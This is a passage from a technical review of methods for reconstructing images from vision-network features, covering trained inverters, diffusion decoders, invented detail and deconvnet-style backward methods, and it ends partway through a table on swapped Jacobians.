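An inverter that ignored the features and always returned the average photograph would have a pixel error of about 71%, because the mean squared distance between two random photographs is twice that between one photograph and the average. The optimised images from the fully connected layers have a higher error than this baseline. The trained inverter has a lower error at every layer, and recovers roughly three quarters of the variance in pixel values at conv5, half at fc6 and a third at fc8.

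The ranking reverses when feature error is the measure. The table has no feature error for the 2015 inverters, but a larger network trained on pixel error alone had an image error of 46% and a feature error of 79% at fc6. An average of preimages need not be a preimage. The toy encoder does not show this, because the average (2,2) also has the code 4. An encoder that outputs the size of the difference between the pixels gives (3,1) and (1,3) the same code, 2, but gives their average the code 0. A blurred photograph similarly lacks the sharp edges that AlexNet's filters respond to.

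Trained inverse networks and optimisation solve different problems, and because their images disagree, neither can be read directly as the content of the layer. The optimised images lack colours and positions that the trained network recovers from the same features, so these losses come largely from the optimisation method. The optimised images are sharper, but in the wrong places, so their detail is not evidence that the layer stored the original's detail.

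Some of the blur may still come from inverter error. The larger network's error at fc6 is 46%, compared with 51% for the 2015 network, so a better inverter could remove at least five points. To test whether the decoder was too weak, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders with the same architecture, letting AlexNet's weights change along with the inverter's. The errors from the higher layers were much lower, and images from conv5 were almost perfect. The decoder can therefore produce good images from a code of that size if the code is trained for reconstruction.

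The autoencoders also had a higher error at conv1 than at conv4, although conv4 receives all its input through conv1. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute this to the deeper decoder used for conv4, which could learn a better prior. Differences in error between layers may therefore be partly due to their decoders.

### Checkerboard patterns

Up-convolutional layers can add a fine grid of light and dark dots to an image. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace this grid to uneven overlap. Each input value contributes to a square of output pixels, and neighbouring squares overlap. If the width of a square is not a multiple of the distance from the start of one square to the start of the next, some pixels receive more contributions than others.

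The AlexNet inverters of 2015 use filters 5 pixels wide with a spacing of 2, so their output pixels receive uneven numbers of contributions. Along one row, the number alternates between 3 and 2. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a pixel receives 9, 6 or 4 contributions, depending on its position in the grid. A network could learn weights that cancel the difference, but Odena and colleagues found that complete cancellation is difficult in practice. Stacking several such layers can create patterns at several scales.

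The pattern appears in the outputs of untrained networks with random weights, so it can't come from the data or the features. It is strongest in unusual colours. A network can produce the average colour by adding a constant at the end, but bright red needs a large contribution from the up-convolutional layers, which also brings in their unevenness. In experiments, enlarging the grid by copying each value and then applying an ordinary convolution removed the pattern. Filters whose width is a multiple of the spacing also help, though less reliably. The follow-up by Dosovitskiy and Brox uses filters 4 pixels wide with a spacing of 2.

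Pixel optimisation can also produce this grid, because working backwards through a convolutional layer is a transposed convolution, the same operation that an up-convolutional layer performs. The gradient can therefore contain the grid too. According to Odena and colleagues, jitter helps because shifting the image at each step cancels out some of the pattern.

### The pull towards the training set

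The posterior mean depends on how common each image is in the training data. When 90% of the toy images are (3,1), the best inverter returns (2.8,1.2) for every image. Its squared error is 0.08 on the common image and 6.48 on the rare one, where it makes the wrong pixel brighter. The average error is 0.72, lower than the 2 for the evenly split data. A low average can therefore hide large errors on unusual images, such as those with an object in an unexpected place, which are often the ones a researcher most wants to check.

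The prior becomes visible when the features don't come from an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox drew each feature independently at random from the range of values it takes on real photographs. The inverters for the fully connected layers turned these vectors into somewhat natural-looking pictures, while the decoders of the autoencoders produced much less natural ones. In the preprint, they read this as a sign that inverting AlexNet's features requires a strong image prior. Since the inverters can make somewhat natural-looking pictures even from random features, a natural appearance is poor evidence that a reconstruction is faithful.

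The pull toward typical training images is weaker when the features carry more information about the input. Blue apples must be rare in ImageNet, but the inverse network still reconstructed a blue apple as blue, because its class scores differed enough from those of red and green apples.

### Other training losses

One common change is to replace squared error with absolute error, which makes the best prediction for each pixel the median of the compatible values. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, trained networks to predict the next frame of a video, where several futures are possible. They argue that absolute error reduces the blur but doesn't eliminate it. Their measure of sharpness rose only from 24.7 to 24.8.

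Using the median introduces other errors. In the toy data with 90% (3,1), the median is (3,1), which is sharp but reversed for the other 10%. With evenly split data, any value from 1 to 3 is equally good for either pixel, so even (3,3) is optimal, although its code is 6. Thin details can also vanish. If a dark whisker one pixel wide is equally likely to lie in any of five columns, the mean is a faint smear across all five, but the median has no whisker because each pixel is light with probability 80%. Colours still fade. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016), a network trained on absolute error coloured a bus grey, and across a set of street scenes its colours covered a narrower range than the real ones.

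Perceptual losses compare activations, as LPIPS does. *Analysis of Different Losses for Deep Learning Image Colorization* (2022) defines the basic version as the squared distance, suitably normalised, between the features that a pretrained network C computes for the two images. The earlier derivation still applies, with C's features in place of pixels: the best output is the image whose features are nearest to the average of the features of all compatible images. This averaging doesn't blur details that can change without affecting C's features, but the loss doesn't constrain those details either. In the follow-up by Dosovitskiy and Brox, autoencoders trained partly on such a loss kept more texture. One of them lost the exact colours because its comparison network had learned to ignore changes of colour.

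*VFMF* (Boduljak, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trains a decoder to turn the features of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, back into pictures. The training loss is the sum of absolute error and LPIPS, a learned perceptual measure, with equal weights.

The toy data show what such a mixture can do. Suppose the perceptual part is the squared error in contrast, the size of the difference between the two pixels. Both (3,1) and (1,3) have a contrast of 2, while grey has a contrast of 0 and is now penalised. The average absolute error is the same for grey as for either real image, so the combined loss has exactly two best answers, (3,1) and (1,3). The inverter returns one of them every time and is wrong for half the images. The features still don't record which pixel is brighter, and now nothing in the output shows that uncertainty. LPIPS is less extreme because its features also depend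 on position, so some averaging remains. Adding an adversarial loss, which rewards images that a second network can't distinguish from photographs, pushes the output further towards invented detail.

Blur can still appear with this decoder when the features lose enough information. Boduljak and colleagues compressed the DINOv2 features at each position from 3,072 numbers to 16, using either principal component analysis, a linear method, or a small learned autoencoder. They then trained decoders on the results. The linear code gave blurry pictures, and the learned code gave much better ones. A decoder with a good prior can sharpen an image without any help from the features, so the pictures alone don't show which code kept more information. But the learned code also did better on a task that doesn't involve judging pictures. On street scenes, a network that labels each region scored 65.6 with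 the learned code, 54.7 with the linear one and 68.4 with the uncompressed features.

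## What do generative decoders invent?

A network trained on squared error returns a blurred average of all the images that fit the features, while a generative decoder returns something close to one of them. For the code 4 in the toy data, where (3,1) and (1,3) are equally common, the decoder returns one or the other, not the grey (2,2). The result looks real, but the decoder has invented which pixel is brighter. In a photograph, invented fur or foliage is as sharp as the parts that the features determine, so a viewer can't tell them apart.

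### Feature and adversarial losses

An adversarial loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which trains alongside the decoder and learns to tell the decoder's images from photographs. This loss falls when the discriminator classifies the decoder's images as real. Blurred averages are easy to tell from photographs, so the loss pushes the decoder away from producing them.

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* inverts AlexNet with a decoder G that minimises a sum of three losses:

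λ_feat ‖C(G(f)) − C(x)‖² − λ_adv log D(G(f)) + λ_img ‖G(f) − x‖².

Here f is the feature vector and x is the original photograph. C is a comparison network, usually AlexNet up to conv5, and D is the probability the discriminator assigns to an image being real. The λs weight the losses.

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested different combinations of losses when inverting fc6. With the pixel loss alone, the images were blurred. Adding the adversarial loss made them sharp, but they no longer showed the original objects, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurred one satisfies both losses. Adding the feature loss as well restored the right objects. With the pixel and feature losses but no adversarial loss, the images were very noisy. All these reconstructions used the same features, so a sharp object in a reconstruction may come from the choice of loss.

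At fc6, using all three losses instead of pixel loss alone produced sharper images. These were further from the originals in pixels, with image error rising from 46% to 55%, but closer in features, with feature error falling from 79% to 48%.

### An adversarial decoder for class scores

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) dropped the pixel and feature losses. Their decoder adapts BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class, to take a classifier's 1,000 class scores instead of a class label. The scores set the scale and offset of the channels in the decoder's normalisation layers. A separate input of 120 random numbers lets the decoder produce different images from the same scores.

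The discriminator receives an image x and a score vector z, and computes

D(x, z) = (w₁ + W₂z)ᵀ Ψ(x),

where Ψ(x) is a list of features that the discriminator extracts from the image. The part with w₁ measures how real the image looks, and the part with W₂z measures how well it fits the scores. A realistic image of the wrong object should therefore do badly on the second part.

Teterwak and colleagues inverted an Inception-V3 and two versions of ResNet-152, one trained to resist adversarial changes. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels. Four people compared the new reconstructions from the robust ResNet with those from the 2016 decoder, retrained on the same scores, and judged the new ones closer to the original 87.5% of the time. The older decoder scored slightly better on LPIPS, at 0.309 against 0.314 (lower is better), probably because it is trained on a very similar measure.

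Teterwak and colleagues concluded that earlier reconstructions had lost the objects because the decoders were weak rather than because the scores lacked the information. The human comparison supports this, since both decoders received the same scores. But a stronger decoder has a stronger prior, and a well-drawn typical dog may look closer to the original than a distorted picture of the right dog. Inception's reconstructions often looked more photographic than the standard ResNet's but matched the originals less well. For example, a red T-shirt was reconstructed as purple with a different design.

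### How a diffusion model arrives at one image

A diffusion model trains on photographs with random noise added, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and learns to predict the noise. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean photograph. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

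The training loss is squared error, so each estimate is again an average of all the clean images that fit the noisy one. The final image is still sharp because small random differences early on grow, step by step, into a definite choice between those images. In the toy data, for example, the left pixel of a noisy image might be brighter than the right one by 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the clean image has a 56% probability of being (3,1), and the estimate is (2.12, 1.88), which is nearly grey. If the noise has fallen to a standard deviation of 1, the same difference raises the probability to 98%, and the estimate is (2.96, 1.04).

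### Diffusion models trained on features

One way to condition a diffusion model on an encoder's features is to train it with them as an extra input. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) does this with a model called RCDM. It receives the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 produces by averaging its last feature map over all positions.

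*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) keeps the spatial positions of the feature map. In a ResNet-50, the last map has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 values each. FeatInv enlarges this map to 32 by 32 positions, passes it through a small convolutional network, and feeds the result into a ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of a diffusion model. It then adds the ControlNet's outputs to those of the original model, a 256-pixel version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights stay fixed. Training on ImageNet took 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs for each encoder.

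Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. They measured the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed features at each position and took the median. They also checked how often the encoder's top class for the original image was also its top class, or among its top five, for the reconstruction.

| Features | Encoder | Cosine similarity | Same top class | In top five | FID |
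|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full map | ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 87% | 12.3 |
| Full map | ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 94% | 7.1 |
| Full map | SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 95% | 11.6 |
| Averaged | ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 22% | 47% | 26.4 |
| Averaged | ConvNeXt | 0.18 | 18% | 42% | 31.0 |
| Averaged | SwinV2 | 0.14 | 23% | 47% | 36.2 |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional classifier, and SwinV2 is a vision transformer.

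The class results are weak evidence that the reconstructions get details right. Neukirch and colleagues also generated images from class names alone, and ResNet-50 assigned 68% of them to the intended class, compared with 63% of reconstructions from its full feature map.

Reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 matched the originals' colours and fine details. Those from ResNet-50 had the right layout but often showed only a loose version of the object. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to the encoders, but the decoder's design can make a larger difference. When they replaced the small convolutional network for SwinV2 with an attention-based one, the share of reconstructions with the same top class as the original fell from 81% to 55%, although the features had not changed. That 26-point drop is larger than the 18-point gap between SwinV2 and ResNet-50. *A Statistical Benchmark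 for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) warns more generally that the performance of such trained components depends heavily on implementation details.

A reconstruction's style can also come from the prior. On artworks, which differ from ImageNet photographs, the ConvNeXt decoder recovered the subject well but the style less closely.

### Steering a pretrained diffusion model

The alternative needs no training. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, left Stable Diffusion unchanged and corrected its course at every step:

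1. Estimate the clean image from the current noisy one.
2. Run the estimate through the encoder and compute the squared distance between its features and the target features.
3. Work backwards through the encoder and the diffusion model to find how the distance changes with the noisy image.
4. Add this gradient, rescaled and with its extreme values clipped, to the predicted noise, and take the step.

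The method uses 1,000 noise levels. It repeats each of the first five 1,000 times, because they fix the layout, and each of the others eight times. One image takes about two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card. The method returns the image whose features came closest to the target. This image often does not come from the last run.

Shirahama and colleagues tested it on 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They used two encoders, a ResNet-50 classifier and a version of CLIP built on the same architecture. For comparison, they measured the distance from each target to the nearest other photograph in the same collection. The table gives mean squared distances to the target features.

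| Image | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion, closest image | 0.076 | 8.6 |
| Guided diffusion, last image | 0.253 | 24.4 |
| Nearest other photograph | 1.27 | 70.7 |
| RCDM | not tested | 277 |

The guided images' features were much closer to the original's than those of RCDM's images, but the guided images didn't always look better. Three graduate students scored how well each image matched the original, from 1 (unrecognisable) to 4 (acceptable). On MS-COCO, the guided images averaged 2.22 and RCDM's 1.86. On ImageNet, both averaged 2.40. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that RCDM has an advantage on ImageNet because it was trained on that dataset. If so, RCDM's prior made up for its poor match to the features.

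Some guided images were badly distorted, including a wolf with broken anatomy. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP may be largely insensitive to anatomy. CLIP gives the distorted wolf and the real one nearly the same features, but this doesn't show that it is insensitive to anatomy in general, because the search looks for images with matching features and may find rare exceptions.

In a smaller test on ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, many of the guided images contained large black regions. Shirahama and colleagues treat these as artefacts and note that they leave only the rest of the image to match the features. They don't establish the cause, but the steering itself may be responsible, because the gradients for this encoder had a much wider range of values than those for the other two. A dark area in such an image is therefore not evidence that the encoder failed to record that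 part of the scene.

Steering also relies on an approximation. The exact correction would require the probability of the target features given the current noisy image. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) explains that estimating this probability directly takes too much computation, because every step needs many clean images and each one requires its own run of the diffusion process. The method of Shirahama and colleagues instead uses the features of one estimated image. That image is an average of the possible clean images, so its features can be some distance from the target even when every one of those clean images matches the target exactly.

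### The price of a sharp image

In the toy data, a decoder that picks (3,1) or (1,3) at random is right half the time. When it is wrong, both pixels are off by 2, so the squared error is 8. Its expected squared error is therefore 4, compared with 2 for the grey average.

The factor of two holds for any data if the decoder samples exactly, which means that it returns each compatible image as often as that image occurs among originals with those features. Let x be the original, y the sample and m the posterior mean. Then

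E‖x − y‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖y − m‖² − 2E[(x − m)·(y − m)].

For given features, x and y are independent draws from the same distribution with mean m, so the last term is zero and the first two are equal. They sum to 2E‖x − m‖², twice the error of the average. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) uses the same argument to show that a decoder for compressed images can achieve perfect realism at no more than twice the squared error.

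Half of an exact sampler's squared error is representation loss and half is inverter error, even though every image it returns is a preimage. Blau and Michaeli (2017) prove in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that some conflict between accuracy and realism is unavoidable. Near the best achievable accuracy, a method can reduce its average error only by producing images that are easier to tell from real ones, and this holds for any measure of error, including SSIM.

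A sharp decoder can have a lower error than an exact sampler. If 90% of the toy images are (3,1), the average has an error of 0.72 and the sampler 1.44. A decoder that always returns (3,1) has an error of 0.8, but it never returns (1,3), so its outputs are less varied than the data. Blau and Michaeli showed the same effect on noisy sheets of handwritten digits with some blank squares. As they added noise, the most likely image for a square was increasingly often blank.

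Even a decoder with the full variety of the data can have a lower error than the sampler. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the lowest possible squared error as

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²,

where D* is the error of the average. P is the distance between the distribution of the outputs and that of real images (the Wasserstein-2 distance), and P* is that distance for the averages. Perfect realism means P = 0, so the lowest error is D* + P*². According to *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021), this is probably below 2D* in most practical cases.

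Suppose a pixel is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the encoder records only whether it is even or odd. A decoder that returns the average of the possible values, 1 for "even" and 2 for "odd", has a mean squared error of 1. An exact sampler, which picks at random between the two values that match the code, has an error of 2. A decoder that picks at random between 0 and 1 for "even" and between 2 and 3 for "odd" also produces all four values equally often, but its error is only 1.5. It achieves this lower error by returning values that contradict the code half the time, such as 1 for "even".

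*High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling* (2022) reports that only exact sampling combines perfect realism with full agreement with the input. This holds for any encoder that always gives an image the same features. If every output keeps the features of its original, the outputs can match the distribution of the data overall only if they also match it within each group of images that share the same features, which is what exact sampling does.

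### Content that contradicts the features and content that they leave open

Generative decoders can invent content that contradicts the features or content that is compatible with them. Suppose the prior allows only (3,1) and (1,3). If the original is (4,1), which has the code 5, a decoder that returns (3,1) contradicts the code. If the original is (3,1) and the decoder returns (1,3), the code could not have prevented the mistake, because both pairs have the same code.

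Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for image restoration in *HalluGen*. They call invented structure *intrinsic* if it conflicts with the measurement and *extrinsic* if it agrees with the measurement but is still wrong. In feature inversion, the encoder takes the place of the measuring device. Encoding the reconstruction again can expose intrinsic errors, within the limits of that test, but detecting extrinsic ones requires the original or other knowledge of the subject.

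Kim and colleagues deliberately produced both kinds in brain scans. They started from blurred, low-resolution versions and steered a diffusion model towards wrong structures in small patches. They compared the mean squared errors within these patches with those of ordinary restorations.

| Restoration | Error in the measurement | Error in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Intrinsic invention | 0.039 | 0.058 |
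| Extrinsic invention | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The extrinsic inventions fitted the measurement better than the ordinary restorations did, although their image error was almost twice as high. Kim and colleagues created these errors on purpose, so the experiment shows that they can occur but not how often. People may also struggle to find invented details. Two experts who marked invented patches in 50 images had low agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement). In Kim and colleagues' examples, images with invented structures scored better than slightly blurred but correct ones on PSNR (a rescaled form of MSE), SSIM and LPIPS.

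Feature decoders also produce content that contradicts the features. Class scores determine the top class, so every image with the same scores as the original also has the same top class. But when Teterwak and colleagues reconstructed correctly classified photographs from their class scores and fed the results back into the classifier, the top class was the same for only 54% with the robust ResNet and 49% with the standard one. ResNet-50's averaged features also determine its top class, because they are the final layer's only input, but FeatInv's reconstructions from these features had the same top class for only 22% of images. Averaging discards positions, which may explain part of the low cosine similarity, but the wrong classes are decoder errors.

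Viewers often cannot tell by eye which kind of invention a picture contains. The purple T-shirt may be inconsistent with Inception's scores, or the scores may not determine the shirt's colour. The same question arises for images that diffusion models reconstruct from brain scans.

A decoder also returns an image when no photograph fits the features. Shirahama and colleagues gave theirs CLIP's features for captions, which lie in a different region from its features for images. The pictures looked nothing like the photographs that the captions described. Their mean squared distance from the target features was 66, compared with less than 0.1 when the features came from photographs. In this case, measuring the distance is a better way to detect the poor fit than looking at the picture.

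### What several samples from the same features reveal

A decoder with a random input can return several images for the same features. Bordes and colleagues propose that the features encode whatever is common to all the images and not what varies greatly between them.

Bordes and colleagues applied this to self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels by giving similar features to altered copies of the same photograph, such as crops and recoloured versions. During training, a small network called the projector sits on top of the main one, and researchers usually discard it afterwards. An animal's pose and size hardly changed between samples generated from the main network's features, but samples generated from the projector's features varied much more. They concluded that most of the invariance arises in the projector. Consistent with this, a separate test found that simple classifiers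 were 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the projector's features than on the main network's.

When Teterwak and colleagues varied the random input, the samples mostly showed small changes in shape, pose, size and position. Some were mirrored left to right, but none of the common variations turned an image upside down. This suggests that the class scores do not encode left-right orientation, which is consistent with the symmetrical averages that trained inverters produce from AlexNet's last layers.

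Content that stays constant across samples may be encoded, but it can also come from the decoder. In the toy data, where 90% of the images are (3,1), even an exact sampler has a 35% chance of returning (3,1) ten times in a row, although the code doesn't specify which pixel is brighter. A collapsed sampler returns the same image every time, so everything in the image looks encoded.

Such a collapse is easy to produce. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that adding a random input to their 2016 decoder would not make its outputs vary, because the training data contain only one image for each set of features and nothing in the loss rewards variety. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee variety either. Teterwak and colleagues warn that their decoder may miss subtle invariances if the discriminator has not learned to detect that kind of variation.

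Samples from steered diffusion models may also vary too little. In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used method that steers by the gradient of a measurement error. They enlarged shrunken photographs eightfold, drawing 50 samples with this method and 50 with a diffusion model trained for the task. The steered samples varied much less, and Xu and colleagues argue that the method is closer to searching for the single most probable image than to sampling. They did not test feature inversion, but Shirahama and colleagues steer their decoder in a similar way. A second run of that decoder reached similar feature distances, so its accuracy is repeatable, but this doesn't show whether its samples cover the range of images compatible with the features.

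Variation among samples can also mislead, because a decoder that fails to use some of the features will vary details that those features specify. Bordes and colleagues concluded from varied RCDM samples that a ResNet-50 trained with labels is largely oblivious to background and style. To check how well the samples matched the features, they ranked 50,000 validation photographs by their distance from each sample in feature space. The original photograph had an average rank between 1.00 and 1.16 with four self-supervised encoders, but 5.65 with the ResNet-50 trained with labels, so some of the variation may be decoder error. A guided decoder by Shirahama and colleagues strengthens this doubt, because it recovered details from a similar ResNet-50 that RCDM tended to lose, such as the red parts of a tarantula's legs.

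Changing the original image, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did with the red apple, is a stronger test than drawing more samples. When Bordes and colleagues turned a photograph grey, the samples from the main network's features also turned grey, so those features record whether an image has colour. A collapsed decoder that always returned a typical coloured image would have failed this test. When they shifted the object vertically, it did not move in the samples. The features may be invariant to vertical position, or the decoder may not use the position information in them. Comparing the features before and after the shift would show which.

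Neukirch and colleagues changed the features directly. They reduced one component of a feature map, such as one associated with a bird's head and breast, to a quarter of its strength. They then decoded the original and altered maps from the same random noise. Any difference between the two images must come from the altered features, since everything else was the same. But the altered map may not correspond to any photograph, in which case the prior still determines part of what changes. When they blended the feature maps of two photographs, the reconstruction usually matched its target worst at an equal mix.

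## Can the network's own computation replace a learned prior?

A trained decoder or diffusion model fills in detail missing from the features using what it learned from other images. Other methods try to recover that detail from the encoder's own computation. They run the photograph through the network, record how each layer processed it, and send the features back through the same layers using those recorded settings. The resulting pictures can be very detailed, but the settings also contain information about the photograph, so the features are no longer the inverter's only input.

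### Deconvolutional networks and pooling locations

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a deconvolutional network, or *deconvnet*, to find out which part of a photograph had caused a given activation. They set every other activation in the layer to zero and repeated three steps until they reached the pixels:

1. Unpool: put each value back where the maximum of its block was.
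2. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
3. Filter: apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Unpooling needs the position of each maximum, which max pooling discards. Zeiler and Fergus therefore recorded these positions in *switches* during the forward pass. Suppose an encoder takes a two-pixel image and outputs the larger value. The images (3,1) and (1,3) both have the code 3, so only the switch lets the deconvnet return (3,0) for the first and (0,3) for the second.

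Zeiler and Fergus noted that the switches are specific to one image, so the reconstruction from a single activation resembles a small piece of that image. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) indicates how much the switches contribute. Its deconvnet pictures contained many of the input's edges with max pooling, but had no discernible structure with average pooling, which has no maximum for switches to record.

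The deconvnet pictures are still good evidence of where an activation came from. For one channel in the fifth layer, the photographs that excited it most had little in common, but the deconvnet pictures showed the grass in their backgrounds. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over some photographs, and a channel's activity dropped strongly when the square covered the structure shown in its deconvnet picture. This test is evidence that the pictures show the right location, but not that their finer detail is right, since that detail may come from the switches.

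### Clear pictures from untrained networks

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that a deconvnet does nearly the same thing as backpropagation, with the same flipped filters and pooling positions. The two differ at the rectification step, where backpropagation passes a gradient only through units that were active for the image, and a deconvnet passes back only positive values. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), applies both rules. It works well even in a network without max pooling, because the record of active units takes the place of the pooling positions.

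Plain gradients look like noise, while guided backpropagation and DeconvNet give clear pictures. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) attributed this clarity to image recovery that has little to do with the network's decision. They proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation from any class score approximately recovers the input image.

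Among many random filters, an image patch activates those that point in roughly its own direction. Averaging these active filters cancels out everything unrelated to the patch and leaves the patch itself. Guided backpropagation computes such an average because it gives every active filter a positive or zero weight. A plain gradient mixes positive and negative weights, so in a random network its sum is noise. The picture that guided backpropagation produces therefore comes from which filters were active, and the choice of starting class score hardly affects it.

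Experiments supported the theory. In a random network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation gave a recognisable picture of a cat. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling, the deconvnet's picture became recognisable too. Small filters also help, because it takes fewer of them to average out the noise. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters, even though its input image was smaller.

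In a trained VGG-16, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture for every class score. Nie and colleagues then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed a lot, but the pictures from the deconvnet and guided backpropagation hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues call this *partial* image recovery because trained convolutional layers remove some patches, such as those without edges. The picture from a VGG-16 with random weights kept every fine detail. So the parts missing from a trained network's picture are better evidence of what it has learned than the parts that remain.

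### From the transpose to an inverse

Sending a signal back along a network's connections does not invert the network. For the encoder that adds its two pixels, the *transpose* multiplies the code by each pixel's weight, which is 1. It turns the code 4 into the image (4,4), whose code is 8. The *pseudo-inverse* returns (2,2), which has the smallest sum of squares of all images with the code 4. Neither map recovers which pixel was brighter in the original image.

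*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, a preprint by Kaixiang Shu, corrects the transpose one stage at a time. Shu argues that inversion needs a record of the local computation that produced the features, rather than another prior or learned decoder. This record includes which units were active, the attention weights, and how each layer would have responded to small changes. It is specific to the source image, even though many images may share the same features.

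The central object is the *Jacobian* J, a matrix that contains the slope of every activation at one stage with respect to every activation at the stage before. Backpropagation multiplies by its transpose, Jᵀ. If activations vary around zero and the relation between the stages is linear, the best linear estimate of the earlier activations from the later ones, u, is

Σ₁ Jᵀ Σ₂⁻¹ u,

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the earlier and later activations. For the adding encoder, J is (1,1). If the pixels are uncorrelated and vary equally, the formula turns the code 4 into (2,2), the same answer as the pseudo-inverse. If the left pixel has three times the variance of the right one, the answer is (3,1). The covariances are therefore a prior about the data, even though the formula contains no picture of what an image should look like.

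The exact correction differs from image to image and is impractical to compute. Shu instead fits fixed matrices for each stage, usually on 4,096 photographs:

1. Run each photograph through the network. Divide the later activations by their number of channels and multiply them by Jᵀ, which gives a signal R.
2. Find the matrix G that best predicts the true earlier activations from R, with a penalty on large entries. In image networks, each spatial frequency has its own matrix, which can mix channels but not frequencies.
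3. Multiply the estimate GR by J and compare the result with the later activations. Send the difference back through Jᵀ, and fit a second matrix D that predicts the remaining error from it.

To invert a new photograph's features, the method runs the photograph forward to obtain every J, then works back from the chosen layer to the pixels. At each stage it computes

y = GR + D Jᵀ(u − J GR),

where u is now the estimate from the stage after it, not the true activations. One backward pass replaces the search.

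Researchers have also learned corrections to the transpose, or *adjoint*, in other inverse problems. *On Learned Operator Correction in Inverse Problems* (2020) considers reconstruction with only an approximate model of the measurements. In one example, the approximate model predicted nearly the same measurements as the accurate one, but its adjoint made the test image impossible to recover without further adjustment. The paper proposes training one network to correct the predicted measurements and another to correct the adjoint's output. The corrected steps no longer follow the gradient of any single objective. In Shu's problem, by contrast, the encoder's Jacobian is exact, and the error comes from using its transpose as an inverse.

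### How much the correction matrices contribute

Shu compares reconstructions with originals by their *pixel cosine*, which is 1 if the images are identical except for overall contrast and near 0 if they are unrelated. Over 1,024 ImageNet photographs, the pixel cosine averaged 0.94 for reconstructions from the last feature map of a ResNet-18 and 0.93 for a ResNet-50. It was lower for two vision transformers, at 0.70 for ViT-B/32 and 0.50 for Swin-T.

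On 16 photographs, Shu also ran a pixel search on ResNet-18's features for 2,000 steps. The resulting images had a pixel cosine of only 0.035 with the originals, compared with 0.939 for the new method, and each took 24 seconds instead of 0.14. But their features matched the target features well, with a cosine of 0.958. In a separate test on 512 photographs, the new method's images had a feature cosine of only 0.65 when Shu ran them back through the network. The pixel search had less information because it received the features without the Jacobians, and Shu does not present the comparison as strictly matched.

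The recorded computation is not enough by itself. On ResNet-18, the uncorrected transpose gave a pixel cosine of 0.0002, although it used the same Jacobians. A single correction matrix for the whole network gave 0.07. Correcting every stage with G raised the cosine to 0.90, and adding D raised it to 0.94. On ViT-B/32, adding D made a much larger difference, raising the cosine from 0.31 to 0.70.

These matrices contain a lot of information from the calibration photographs. For ResNet-50 they take up 25 GiB, or about 3.4 billion complex numbers, more than a hundred times the number of weights in the network. For ViT-B/32, the pixel cosine rose from 0.13 with 512 calibration photographs to 0.70 with 4,096. Shu acknowledges that the matrices can hold a linear prior learned from these photographs. The choice of photographs matters less than the number. Fitting the matrices on one of three datasets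 (ImageNet, pets or birds) and testing them on another lowered the pixel cosine by an average of about 0.005 for ResNet-18 and about 0.06 for ViT-B/32.

### Features from one photograph, Jacobians from another

The main objection to such methods is that the source photograph may leak into the result through the recorded computation. With the larger-pixel encoder, for example, if the code 3 comes from (1,3) but the switch comes from (3,1), the deconvnet returns (3,0), which resembles the image that supplied the switch.

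Shu ran this kind of test on 512 photographs, combining each photograph's Jacobians with the features of another. The table gives pixel cosines.

| Network | Own features: similarity to source | Swapped features: similarity to the photograph that supplied the Jacobians | Swapped features: similarity to the photograph that supplied the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.023 |
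| Swin-T | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.031 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.692 | 0.100 | 0.249 |

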